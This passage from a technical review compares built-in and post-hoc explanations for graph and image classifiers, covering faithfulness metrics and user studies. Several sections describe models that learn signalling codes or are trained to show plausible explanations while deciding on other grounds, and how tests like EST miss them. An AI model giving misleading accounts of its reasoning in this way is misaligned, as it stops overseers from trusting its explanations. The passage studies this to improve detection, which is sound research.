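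To check that GIN used the right atoms, Proszewska and colleagues replaced them with carbon. GIN's F1 fell from 99.8 to 0 for finding boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indoles. These drops are much better evidence than high accuracy alone. But eight of the nine atoms in an indole's rings are already carbon, so the test shows that GIN needs the nitrogen without showing how much of the double ring it uses. Proszewska and colleagues left the ring tasks out of this check, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee the network relies only on the intended pattern.

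Proszewska and colleagues present B-XAIC as a fair way to compare post-hoc methods with models that have built-in explanations, and they include ProtGNN. But they applied the same explainers to ProtGNN as to the ordinary networks, so, as in AIM, the scores don't cover its prototypes.

ProtGNN was also much worse at some of the tasks. With a GIN backbone, its F1 for counting rings, averaged over the two classes, was 78.7, compared with 99.5 for GIN alone. Across the models tested, explanation scores correlated strongly with predictive performance on this task (0.93), but the correlation was close to zero for finding single atoms. A low explanation score for ProtGNN on ring counting could therefore just mean that the network hadn't learned to count rings.

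## Are built-in explanations faithful to the models that give them?

Serra and Niepert scored explanations from L2xGNN and five post-hoc methods against answers planted in the data, but they didn't test whether any of the explanations were faithful to the models. They considered L2xGNN's explanations faithful by design and pointed out that the post-hoc explanations weren't guaranteed to be.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case that built-in explanations are faithful, when she urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere, because it is a second, simpler account of it. A built-in explanation avoids this error because it is part of the model's own calculation.

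Serra and Niepert also distrusted the usual tests. One test swaps bonds a–b and c–d for a–c and b–d, then checks whether the explanation still accounts for the prediction. In chemistry, this swap can produce a very different compound, so they saw no reason to expect similar predictions. Their objection is fair, but they replaced the test with a definition of faithfulness that L2xGNN meets automatically and post-hoc methods can't meet, so it is no use for comparing them.

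In short, L2xGNN is a selector of bonds followed by a classifier. If $A$ is the set of bonds, $X$ the atoms' features and $Z$ the chosen bonds, then

$$Z=\mathrm{select}(A,X),\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{classify}(Z,X)$$

Dropped bonds are guaranteed to pass no messages, because $A$ doesn't appear in the second equation. But the rest of the molecule can still affect the prediction, since the classifier takes all of $X$ as input and the selector takes all of $A$. The classifier may also not use some of the bonds it receives, because L2xGNN keeps a fixed share of the molecule's bonds even when the prediction needs fewer.

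### An irrelevant bond as a signal

Suppose every graph in the ring task contains a carbon skeleton, a separate oxygen molecule (O–O) and a separate nitrogen molecule (N–N). The oxygen and nitrogen molecules are the same in every graph, so they carry no information about rings. The selector can keep only one bond. It detects whether there is a ring by comparing the numbers of carbon atoms and carbon bonds. If there is a ring, it ranks O–O first and N–N second, and otherwise it reverses the order. The classifier predicts "ring" when it receives O–O and "no ring" when it receives N–N.

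| Change to the graph with the four-carbon skeleton | Bond selected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | O–O | ring |
| Keep only the oxygen molecule | O–O | ring |
| Remove the O–O bond | N–N | no ring |
| Keep O–O but remove one bond of the carbon ring | N–N | no ring |

This model is always right, and its explanation meets Serra and Niepert's definition because only the O–O bond passes messages. The explanation also passes the standard tests of sufficiency (the second row) and necessity (the third). But a chemist can't learn from it why the model answered "ring". Only the last row shows this problem, because the prediction changes while the explanation is still in place.

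L2xGNN would struggle to learn this code because it usually weighs each bond after a single round of messages, and no message from the carbon skeleton can reach the stray molecules. But its definition of faithfulness allows the code, and a selector that took in information from more of the graph could use it.

### Comparison with random subgraphs

In 2023, Christiansen and colleagues tested whether built-in explanations for graph models are as faithful as they are reputed to be. They used ProtGNN, GISST and two versions of PIGNN. GISST learns an importance score for each edge and feature, and is penalised for using many of them. PIGNN compares individual nodes with prototypes. Its PIGNN+P version takes its prototype layer from ProtoPNet, and PIGNN+T takes it from another image model, TesNet. The datasets were MUTAG, BA-2Motifs, BAMultiShapes and BBBP, a set of 2,039 molecules labelled by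 whether they cross the blood-brain barrier.

For an explanation $h$ of a graph $G$ with true label $y$, the measures were

$$\mathrm{Unf}=1-\exp\!\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p(Y|G)\,\|\,p(Y|h))\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_-=\big|[\hat y(G)=y]-[\hat y(h)=y]\big|,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_+=\big|[\hat y(G)=y]-[\hat y(G\setminus h)=y]\big|$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A sufficient explanation has a low $\mathrm{Unf}$ and $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, and a necessary one has a high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$. These are some of the averages over five runs, next to the scores of random subgraphs of the same size:

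| Model and dataset | $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | Random | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, BBBP | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST, BBBP | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| GISST, MUTAG | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| PIGNN+T, BA-2Motifs | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| PIGNN+P, BA-2Motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

PIGNN+P had the most faithful explanations on BBBP and the least faithful on BA-2Motifs, even though it classified every BA-2Motifs graph correctly. Removing its explanation from a BA-2Motifs graph almost never changed the model's prediction, while removing a random subgraph changed it half the time.

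Excluding ProtGNN on the two synthetic datasets, where it classified badly, leaves 14 combinations of model and dataset. The explanations scored better than the random subgraphs on $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ in 11 of them but on $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ in only 7, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Christiansen and colleagues say the models are better at giving necessary explanations than sufficient ones, but by their own definitions these results suggest the opposite.

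These results are enough to show that built-in explanations shouldn't be assumed faithful without testing. They show less clearly how unfaithful the explanations are, because the networks had to classify fragments unlike the graphs they were trained on. For ProtGNN and PIGNN, another reason is that the scores measure subgraphs translated from prototypes. The faithfulness of kernel networks' explanations is also in doubt, though, because Proszewska and Siddharth found that damaging the learned graphs hardly changed the explanations.

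### How information leaks past the explanation

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, looked for causes in the models' design. They call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. A strictly faithful explanation is both. In practice they measure the average change in output, $d$, over a chosen set of alterations:

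$$\mathrm{Suf}=e^{-\mathbb{E}[d(\text{rest altered})]},\quad \mathrm{Nec}=1-e^{-\mathbb{E}[d(\text{explanation altered})]},\quad \mathrm{Faith}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Suf}\cdot\mathrm{Nec}}{\mathrm{Suf}+\mathrm{Nec}}$$

They identify four design features that stop the rest of the graph from influencing the classifier:

- The classifier reads the nodes' original features, because the selector's embeddings already contain information from neighbouring nodes.
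- The selector gives rejected parts a weight of exactly zero.
- The final pooling step includes only the selected nodes.
- Nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours.

GISST and two similar models, GSAT and RAGE, lack both the zero weights and the restricted pooling, so a rejected edge can still carry a weak message. L2xGNN meets more of the listed conditions, but its pooling step includes every atom.

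Adding the missing features had mixed results. With restricted pooling, GSAT's faithfulness on BBBP rose from 0.27 to 0.33 with no loss of accuracy. Exact zeros raised RAGE's faithfulness from 0.33 to 0.46 but made GSAT almost impossible to train on a synthetic dataset, where its accuracy fell from 92 to 53 per cent. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that blocking leaks isn't enough, because if a change to an irrelevant part of the graph changes the selector's output, even a perfectly isolated classifier may give a different prediction.

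Unlike the usual versions, their necessity test also penalises irrelevant edges, because it removes a fixed number of edges. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters. A test that removes each edge with a probability of 0.3 will remove the important one 30 per cent of the time, whatever the explanation's size. A test that always removes two edges at random will remove it 50 per cent of the time if the explanation has four edges, but 20 per cent of the time if it has ten. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent, the usual score rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21, while the fixed-number score fell from 0.54 to 0.34.

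How the test alters the graph can also change which model ranks higher. When the test could replace the rest of the graph with part of a different graph, GSAT scored lower on sufficiency (0.78) than LECI, another model with a selector (0.81). When the test only removed edges, GSAT scored higher (0.84) than LECI (0.82).

### What training rewards

Training a model with a selector usually minimises prediction error plus a penalty for large explanations. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analysed this objective for GISST, GSAT and related models. They assumed that the model is always right, that selection is all-or-nothing, and that the classifier would also be right about complete graphs. Under these conditions, training reaches its optimum exactly when each explanation is a smallest possible subgraph that gives the same prediction as the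 complete graph. They call such a subgraph a trivial explanation.

If the task is to detect a motif, a trivial explanation is a good one. For example, the smallest subgraph that a ring detector labels "ring" is a ring, and putting back other parts of the molecule never changes the label. The ring is therefore a prime implicant explanation, meaning a subgraph that guarantees the prediction no matter which other parts are present, and that would lose this guarantee if any part of it were removed.

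For other tasks, trivial explanations can hide what the model does. For example, one classifier might check whether a molecule has any bond, and another whether every atom has a bond. Both classify a three-atom ring as positive, and any single bond is a trivial explanation for either result. Their prime implicant explanations differ. One bond is enough for the first classifier, but the second needs two, because a single bond could leave the third atom isolated.

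Even a correct trivial explanation can have a faithfulness score of zero. For example, when a model predicts whether a molecule has any bonds, its explanation may name just one of several. Removing that bond doesn't change the prediction, so the explanation isn't necessary.

Azzolin and colleagues expect many post-hoc methods to have the same problem, since GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also look for small subgraphs that preserve the prediction. This weakness is therefore no reason to prefer either kind of explainer. For tasks such as counting, they suggest adding a simple, readable rule alongside the selector. When the task was to decide whether a graph had more red or blue nodes, the combined model used only the rule and classified almost every graph correctly. A subgraph can't express that rule or the comparison made by the bond-counting network.

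The proof assumes that the classifier would be right about complete graphs, but in a real model it only has to be right about what the selector sends it. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption and found that a code like the stray bonds can also be optimal. They prove this for five models, including GSAT and SMGNN, a modified version of GISST, provided that every graph contains one irrelevant node for each class.

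The size penalty can even favour the code. SMGNN, which can select atoms instead of bonds, uses a penalty of $\lambda|h|/|V|$, where $|h|$ is the number of selected nodes, $|V|$ is the number in the graph, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The four-carbon graph with its two stray molecules has eight atoms. Selecting the carbon ring and selecting one oxygen atom as a signal both give zero prediction error, but the penalty is $3\lambda/8$ for the ring and $\lambda/8$ for the oxygen atom.

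### Codes in trained models

To see whether models can learn such codes, Azzolin and colleagues rewarded three of them for selecting particular irrelevant nodes. In one dataset, the task was to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes. The models learned to select a green node for one class and a violet node for the other, although every graph contained both. In others, the signals were background patches in pictures of digits, or punctuation marks in sentences. GSAT's accuracy on MUTAG fell only from 80.6 to 79.6 per cent, while its explanations matched the chosen signals with an F1 of 95.0. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the F1 was above 92 in 11.

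Researchers have trained models to give the explanations people would expect while basing their predictions on other information. A built-in explanation that scores highly against a planted answer is therefore not necessarily faithful.

They then checked how often existing tests would reject the misleading explanations, and proposed a new one, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $h$, removes various combinations of other nodes and edges, and reports the largest change in the model's output $f$:

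$$\mathrm{EST}(h,G)=\max_{h\subseteq S\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(S)\big)$$

This includes the alteration that exposed the stray-bond code. AIM's sufficiency score uses similar alterations but takes the average, so a few revealing ones can get lost. In the experiment, a sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any of up to 50 alterations changed the predicted class. These are the percentages of misleading SMGNN explanations that three tests rejected:

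| Dataset | Remove everything else | Remove random edges | EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| Sentences | 8 | 4 | 54 |
| MUTAG | 59 | 72 | 96 |
| Digits | 88 | 99 | 100 |

EST was the most reliable, but it missed about half the misleading explanations on two datasets. It can also reject a good explanation because an altered graph is out of distribution, and it can't detect padding. When GSAT, trained normally, gave entire sentences as explanations, EST rejected none of them.

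Codes also appeared when models were not rewarded for producing them. SMGNN classified 98.9 per cent of the red-and-blue graphs correctly while highlighting green and violet nodes, and EST rejected 86.8 per cent of its explanations. On the digits, SMGNN highlighted the background, while GSAT highlighted the digits themselves. EST rejected only 2.4 per cent of GSAT's explanations. Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that encouraged very small explanations, so codes may be rarer in ordinary use.

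### The picture and the prototype

Prototype networks for images have a different gap, between the similarity score the model uses and the highlighted patch the user sees. FunnyBirds had already shown that only about half of ProtoPNet's matching patches shared a bird part. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, July 2025) proposed a way to test for this gap on images without removable parts. The paper applied 22 measures, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, whose classes can share prototypes. The test images were photographs of birds, other animals and cars.

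For each of an image's five most active prototypes, they draw a box around the most relevant 5 per cent of pixels, add slight noise to everything outside it, and run the network again. If the box contains what the prototype responded to, its similarity score $s$ should stay about the same. The measure is the relative change:

$$\mathrm{PSC}=\frac{|s(x)-s(\bar x)|}{s(x)}$$

where $\bar x$ is the noisy image. A fall in similarity from 4 to 3 gives 0.25, which suggests that the prototype also used something outside the box. Other measures record whether the best match moves to a different place.

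Slight noise keeps the image close to the training data but leaves most of the information outside the box intact. A small change in the model's response is therefore weak evidence that the box is complete. Large boxes also have an advantage because they leave less of the image to disturb. Schlinge and colleagues separately measure how much of the object and the background the highlighted area covers, which helps identify explanations that do well only because they highlight a large area.

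ProtoPNet finds the relevant pixels by enlarging the similarity map, on the assumption that each cell corresponds to the same place in the photograph. Some researchers instead use Prototypical Relevance Propagation, a post-hoc method that traces the similarity score back to the pixels. The resulting picture is therefore partly a post-hoc explanation, even though the prototype is built in. The method used to highlight the pixels can determine the result of comparing such a picture with a Grad-CAM heatmap, so researchers should test that method separately from the prototypes' role in the prediction.

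### An imperfect explanation may still be the better one

Defenders of built-in explanations can reply that these faults matter only if post-hoc methods do better. A built-in explanation that fails a third of the time would still be the best available if post-hoc explanations failed half the time. Christiansen and colleagues didn't test any post-hoc methods, and in their main experiments Azzolin and colleagues compared models with selectors to one another.

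There is also a theoretical argument for using a selector. Azzolin and colleagues considered ordinary graph networks that never give two different graphs the same embedding, an ideal that GIN was designed to approach. They proved that the only strictly faithful explanation of such a network's classification is the entire input graph, because every edge affects the output at least slightly. A model with a selector can have a smaller strictly faithful explanation, which is an advantage, but under the strict standard a negligible influence counts as much as a decisive one. A post-hoc subgraph that accounts for nearly all of a prediction fails that standard, even though it would be far more useful than a stray oxygen bond.

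Post-hoc methods are also partly protected against codes, because the network they explain was trained without them and so never learned to read their signals. They can still find odd fragments that happen to produce the right answer, but a selector and a classifier that are trained together can develop a code that works for every graph.

One way to test the reply is to apply a post-hoc method such as SubgraphX to the whole of a model with a selector, then use EST to compare its subgraph with a built-in one of equal size. Both explanations would then have the same form and explain the same model. If the model relies on what it selects, SubgraphX should have difficulty producing a more faithful explanation than the built-in one. In the stray-bond model, though, SubgraphX could reveal that the carbon bonds affect the answer, and its explanation would then be more faithful.

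## Can people's success at a shared task compare explanations of any kind?

EST can compare a built-in subgraph with one from SubgraphX because both explanations have the same form. When the forms differ, researchers can give people the same task with each explanation and count how often they get it right, without converting the explanations. For example, a heatmap and a set of prototypes need different deletion tests, but a person can look at either one and judge whether the model's prediction is correct.

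In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used people's success at a shared task to compare Grad-CAM with three built-in explanations: BagNet's heatmaps and the prototypes of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and put 50 in each of 19 studies. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

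### Two tasks and four displays

In the agreement task, participants see a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction. They rate the prediction on a four-point scale from "confident it is incorrect" to "confident it is correct". Each person judges ten photographs, and the model's prediction is correct for five of them, so random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50 per cent.

In the distinction task, participants see four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and pick the one for the correct class. Random guessing is correct 25 per cent of the time. The four classes are the model's four highest-scoring classes if it classified the photograph correctly, and its top three plus the true class if it did not.

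Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that participants couldn't answer from general knowledge. They tested all four explanations on photographs of 200 bird species, which few people can tell apart, and also tested the two heatmaps on ImageNet.

Each explanation had its own display. In the distinction task, the four heatmaps shared one colour scale, so a class with stronger evidence looked redder. For ProtoPNet, participants saw about ten pairs of image patches per class and rated how similar each pair looked. Kim and colleagues removed the similarity scores and class weights from this display and shuffled the pairs.

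ProtoTree is a decision tree with 511 nodes. At each node, the model checks whether the photograph contains a certain prototype and takes one of two branches. The full path can have ten steps, which overwhelmed people in early trials. So in the distinction task, participants saw the model's path up to the last two nodes and made those two choices themselves, ending at one of four species.

### Results on birds

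| Explanation | Network's accuracy (%) | Agreement, model right (%) | Agreement, model wrong (%) | Distinction, model right (%) | Distinction, model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 72.4 | 32.8 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 74.2 | 75.6 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.9 | 73.2 | 46.4 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 81.7 | 66.0 | 37.2 | 33.8 | – |

In the agreement task, participants accepted most predictions, whether right or wrong. With Grad-CAM, for example, they accepted 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Participants' average accuracy, with correct and incorrect predictions weighted equally, was 60 per cent for ProtoPNet, 59 for BagNet, 53 for Grad-CAM and 52 for ProtoTree.

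Grad-CAM therefore performed close to chance on one task and clearly the best on the other. In the distinction task, it led ProtoPNet by 16.7 points, which gives a t-statistic of about 2.6 if the participants are treated as independent samples. ProtoPNet's lead over BagNet isn't significant by the same calculation.

Grad-CAM's success probably comes more from showing which class the network favoured than from showing whether it was right. When the network was right, the class it predicted was also the true class. When it was wrong, participants chose correctly 53.6 per cent of the time when asked which class it had predicted, but found the true class only 26.4 per cent of the time.

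The shared colour scale may explain this. The network used here was a ResNet-50. In that network, the average value of a class's Grad-CAM map, taken before negative values are set to zero, is proportional to the class's logit, apart from an additive constant. The predicted class therefore tends to have the reddest map, and a participant could pick it out without considering which part of the bird was red.

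### What stays unequal

The colours of the heatmaps gave participants some information about the class scores, while ProtoPNet's display had no scores. The distinction task also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree only on correctly classified photographs, so it couldn't measure whether people would notice an error by either model. ProtoPNet's participants saw four photographs each instead of ten, and they took about twice as long to complete the study as the Grad-CAM group.

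Prototype explanations also include photographs of other birds. The supplementary material for *HIVE* describes a version of the agreement task that added three example photographs of the predicted class to each heatmap. Participants' average accuracy on birds rose from 53 to 60 per cent for Grad-CAM and from 59 to 64 for BagNet. ProtoPNet's apparent advantage over Grad-CAM on this task may therefore come from giving people photographs to compare, not from the prototypes.

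A group that saw only the example photographs would have helped to separate the two. Kim and colleagues left out a group without explanations because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for their answers. That is true of the original heatmap displays, but participants who see photographs of the predicted species do have a basis for answering.

People can also succeed by elimination. In a related task, people see images that strongly activate a feature of a network and images that don't, then choose which of two new images activates it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports a control experiment that replaced the strongly activating images with ones that revealed almost nothing about the feature. For a ResNet-50, participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence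 that people understood an explanation.

Scores also depend on the dataset. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 51.2 per cent in the distinction task when the model was right, 20 points lower than on birds, and BagNet scored 38.4 per cent. Comparing ProtoPNet's result on birds with Grad-CAM's on ImageNet would wrongly put ProtoPNet ahead.

The remaining difference is the network itself. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could remove this difference, because it produces prototypes for a trained network without changing the network's predictions. The method multiplies the network's last feature maps by a matrix and the classifier's weights by the inverse of that matrix, so the two changes cancel out. Training adjusts the matrix until each feature map responds to a more distinct pattern, and the training images that activate a map most become its prototypes. One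 group could then see a network's prototypes while another saw Grad-CAM heatmaps from the same network.

Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it. The average answers were 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. For BagNet on birds, the low-risk answers were 6 to 7 points, about the same as the actual accuracy gap between BagNet and the ResNet-50. But Grad-CAM heatmaps can explain the ResNet-50's predictions, so the real choice is between two models with explanations, which the question didn't cover.

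### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation might help people anticipate a model's behaviour even if it doesn't help them spot errors. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using film reviews that a network classified as positive or negative and personal records from which it predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Together they completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers.

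In the forward test, participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predict the model's output for new cases. They then study the same 16 examples with explanations added and predict the same new cases again. The new cases come without explanations both times, because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, for instance, displays an estimate of the model's output.

In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predict the output for the edited version. They then repeat the task with an explanation of the original prediction. In one example, the model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. LIME had attributed the original prediction mostly to "funny" and "moment", which were still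 in the edited review, so a reader could correctly infer that the prediction would stay positive.

Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by giving the true label. Participants also had to answer every question, so a method couldn't gain an advantage by applying only to a few easy cases.

The study tested LIME, Anchor, a prototype model, a decision-boundary method, and a combination of all four. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that eventually changes the prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

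| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype model | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy before (%)* | *62.7* | *70.7* | *69.7* | *63.1* |

Only LIME's change on tabular data (p = 0.014) and the prototype model's change on counterfactual tests (p = 0.032) were significant. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 comparisons. The intervals are also too wide to rank the methods. The prototype model's gain was 9.5 points, plus or minus 8.6, and LIME's gain on the same test has a margin of plus or minus 10.6.

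Measuring each person's improvement is still a major advance on HIVE, because it accounts for what people can do without the explanation. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same material twice. But several scores fell in the second round, so practice probably didn't help much.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate the explanation from the model. The prototype model replaces the original network's final layer and makes its own predictions. It was nearly as accurate as the original, at 80.6 per cent versus 80.9 on text and 81.9 per cent versus 83.5 on tabular data, but one model could still be easier to predict than the other.

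Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers, so asking people to rate explanations is a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help them answer correctly.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase test to evaluate language models' explanations of their own behaviour, with both people and language models as judges. Replacing people with programs is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can do the task without using the explanations.

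### Objections to HIVE and an alternative

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) argue that HIVE is unsuitable for prototype models. They object that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently, that HIVE assumes each fragment of an explanation makes sense on its own, and that its display does not reflect how the models decide. ProtoPNet weighs prototypes from every class by how strongly they match, whereas HIVE sorts them by class and hides the match strengths.

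The objection to the display is the strongest. Removing the scores from ProtoPNet leaves out part of its explanation, so a poor result may be due to the display. The objection to ratings matters more for HIVE's finding that prototype models' measure of similarity differs from people's than for the distinction task, where people choose one of four options.

That finding is also weaker for ProtoPNet than it sounds. Kim and colleagues looked for a negative correlation between people's ratings and the model's ordering of the prototypes, and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was significant, but the p-values match a calculation with only ten data points, so the tests could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. For ProtoTree, the correlation was just 0.06.

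Davoodi and colleagues replaced HIVE's tasks with three experiments on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. They tested six prototype models and ACE, a method that finds recurring image patches without classifying anything. Every classifier used the same backbone, ResNet-18. The researchers outlined the active area of each prototype instead of drawing a box around it.

In the first two experiments, people compared two prototypes, or two pairs of matching patches, and picked the better one. Other rounds also let them answer "both" or "none", which shows how many were acceptable. In the third experiment, people saw a photograph's ten most active prototypes, each with its relative strength and a class number, and predicted the model's answer. These are the results for five of the models:

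| Model | Prototype acceptable (%) | Matching patches similar (%) | Model's answer predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

People predicted ProtoPNet's answer almost every time, even though they saw a resemblance in only 40 per cent of its matching patches. They may not have needed the pictures, since the answer is fairly obvious from the numbers if seven of the ten prototypes, including the strongest, have the same class number. The third experiment therefore mainly tests whether people can follow the model's last step. When HIVE removed the scores and tested the pictures, people did much worse.

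The 96 per cent also excludes the harder cases, because Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. That was true of only 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool matched the complete model's decision only 39 per cent of the time.

Davoodi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the matches are poor because a prototype only has to be closer to images of its own class than to images of other classes. It can therefore work well without resembling the images of its own class. One TesNet with a single prototype for each of seven classes was about 88 per cent accurate, but its matching patches looked very different.

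The first experiment has a different weakness, because participants were told that a good patch contains identifying parts of the animal or car. A model that used the sea in the background to recognise gulls would lose points for a prototype that accurately showed the sea.

The study also gave up the comparison of different kinds of explanation that HIVE was designed for, because it stayed closer to how prototype models work. It includes no Grad-CAM or BagNet heatmaps, and it left ProtoTree out of the third experiment because the tree didn't fit the display. *LucidPPN* (2024) stayed closer to HIVE by asking people to predict a model's decision from the evidence for its top two classes, without scores. It used photographs that both compared models had classified correctly. This made the images equal for both models, but predicting a model's decision again meant finding the right answer.

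### A pilot study with IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, returned to comparing different forms of explanation. Their model, IsoPartFormer, divides an object into parts and processes each one separately. It compares individual parts and pairs of parts with learned prototypes, then adds up the results to get the class scores. Once the model has chosen the parts, pixels outside a part can't affect that part's contribution.

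They compared this explanation with Grad-CAM, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer, a transformer that shows the parts it found and a heatmap of their importance. The test adapted HIVE's two tasks to photographs of birds. Each of 33 participants saw all four explanations, three times per task, which gave 792 responses. The models were wrong about half the time. Ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals:

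| Explanation | Found the true class (%) | Found the model's prediction (%) | Agreement task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 (33–53) | 51.5 | 53.4 (44–63) |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 (31–49) | 38.4 | 64.6 (56–73) |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 (31–46) | 46.5 | 54.7 (45–65) |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 (18–33) | 33.3 | 50.8 (41–60) |

The agreement score is the average of two accuracies, one on right predictions and one on wrong predictions. Guessing would give 25 per cent on both questions about classes.

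IsoPartFormer came first on the distinction task, but it beat Grad-CAM by only three answers out of 99 (p = 0.81). Only its lead over PDiscoFormer was significant (p = 0.02). Tomczyk and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and tripling that p-value to account for the three comparisons on the task would give 0.06. They also reported no significance test for how often people found the model's prediction, so their suggestion that faithful explanations make decisions easier to anticipate is still a hypothesis. A larger study is under way.

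Grad-CAM did best on the agreement task, although its results on that task in HIVE were close to chance. In HIVE, it led the distinction task by a wide margin. Different photographs, participants and displays may all have contributed to this reversal, which makes it hard to say in general which task suits Grad-CAM.

Here too, some displays gave more information than others. The IsoPartFormer display showed the percentage that each part contributed, next to a photograph of the class, and the instructions encouraged participants to consider both. The Grad-CAM display showed only a heatmap, and the ProtoViT display showed matching patches without scores. Having each participant see all four explanations reduces the effect of differences between people, but it can't separate the value of an explanation from the value of a more informative display.

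### Useful explanations can be unfaithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Such a system would do very well on HIVE's agreement task.

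A real explainer could have a milder version of this advantage without anyone intending it. If its heatmaps look tidier when the network is confident, and the network is usually right when confident, people can use tidiness as a sign of accuracy. A number showing the network's confidence might help them just as much.

A faithful explanation can also be hard to use. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so choosing the reddest of four maps should reveal its prediction. In HIVE, people identified the prediction 50.4 per cent of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0 per cent when it was wrong. BagNet had the best average on FunnyBirds, but its heatmaps for the leading classes looked too similar for people to tell apart.

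In the pilot, more faithful explanations weren't always more useful, either. Tomczyk and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between each part's claimed importance and the effect of removing it. The correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT, yet people did better with ProtoViT than with PDiscoFormer on both tasks.

Asking people to predict the model's behaviour brings the test closer to measuring faithfulness, but the result can depend on whether they see the explanation while they predict. If they do, as in HIVE, then for the model that highlights a stray oxygen bond whenever it predicts "ring", they can learn after a few examples that the highlighted bond means "ring" and be right every time. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, the new molecules come without explanations and all contain the same stray bonds, so knowing what the highlight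 means wouldn't help.

Their counterfactual test could reveal the code directly. A participant who believed the explanation would expect the answer to stay "ring" after a carbon bond was removed, because the oxygen bond is still there, but the answer changes. A chemist might still predict the change from knowing what a ring is, so the test needs to measure accuracy before and after people see the explanation.

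## Can a program that predicts the model's answers compare them instead?

Hase and Bansal's 32 students couldn't complete enough tests to rank the explanations they saw. A program can take the same kind of test on thousands of examples. This program, the predictor, tries to guess the first model's outputs with and without explanations, and the improvement is the explanations' score. If $A$ is the share of outputs it guesses correctly, then

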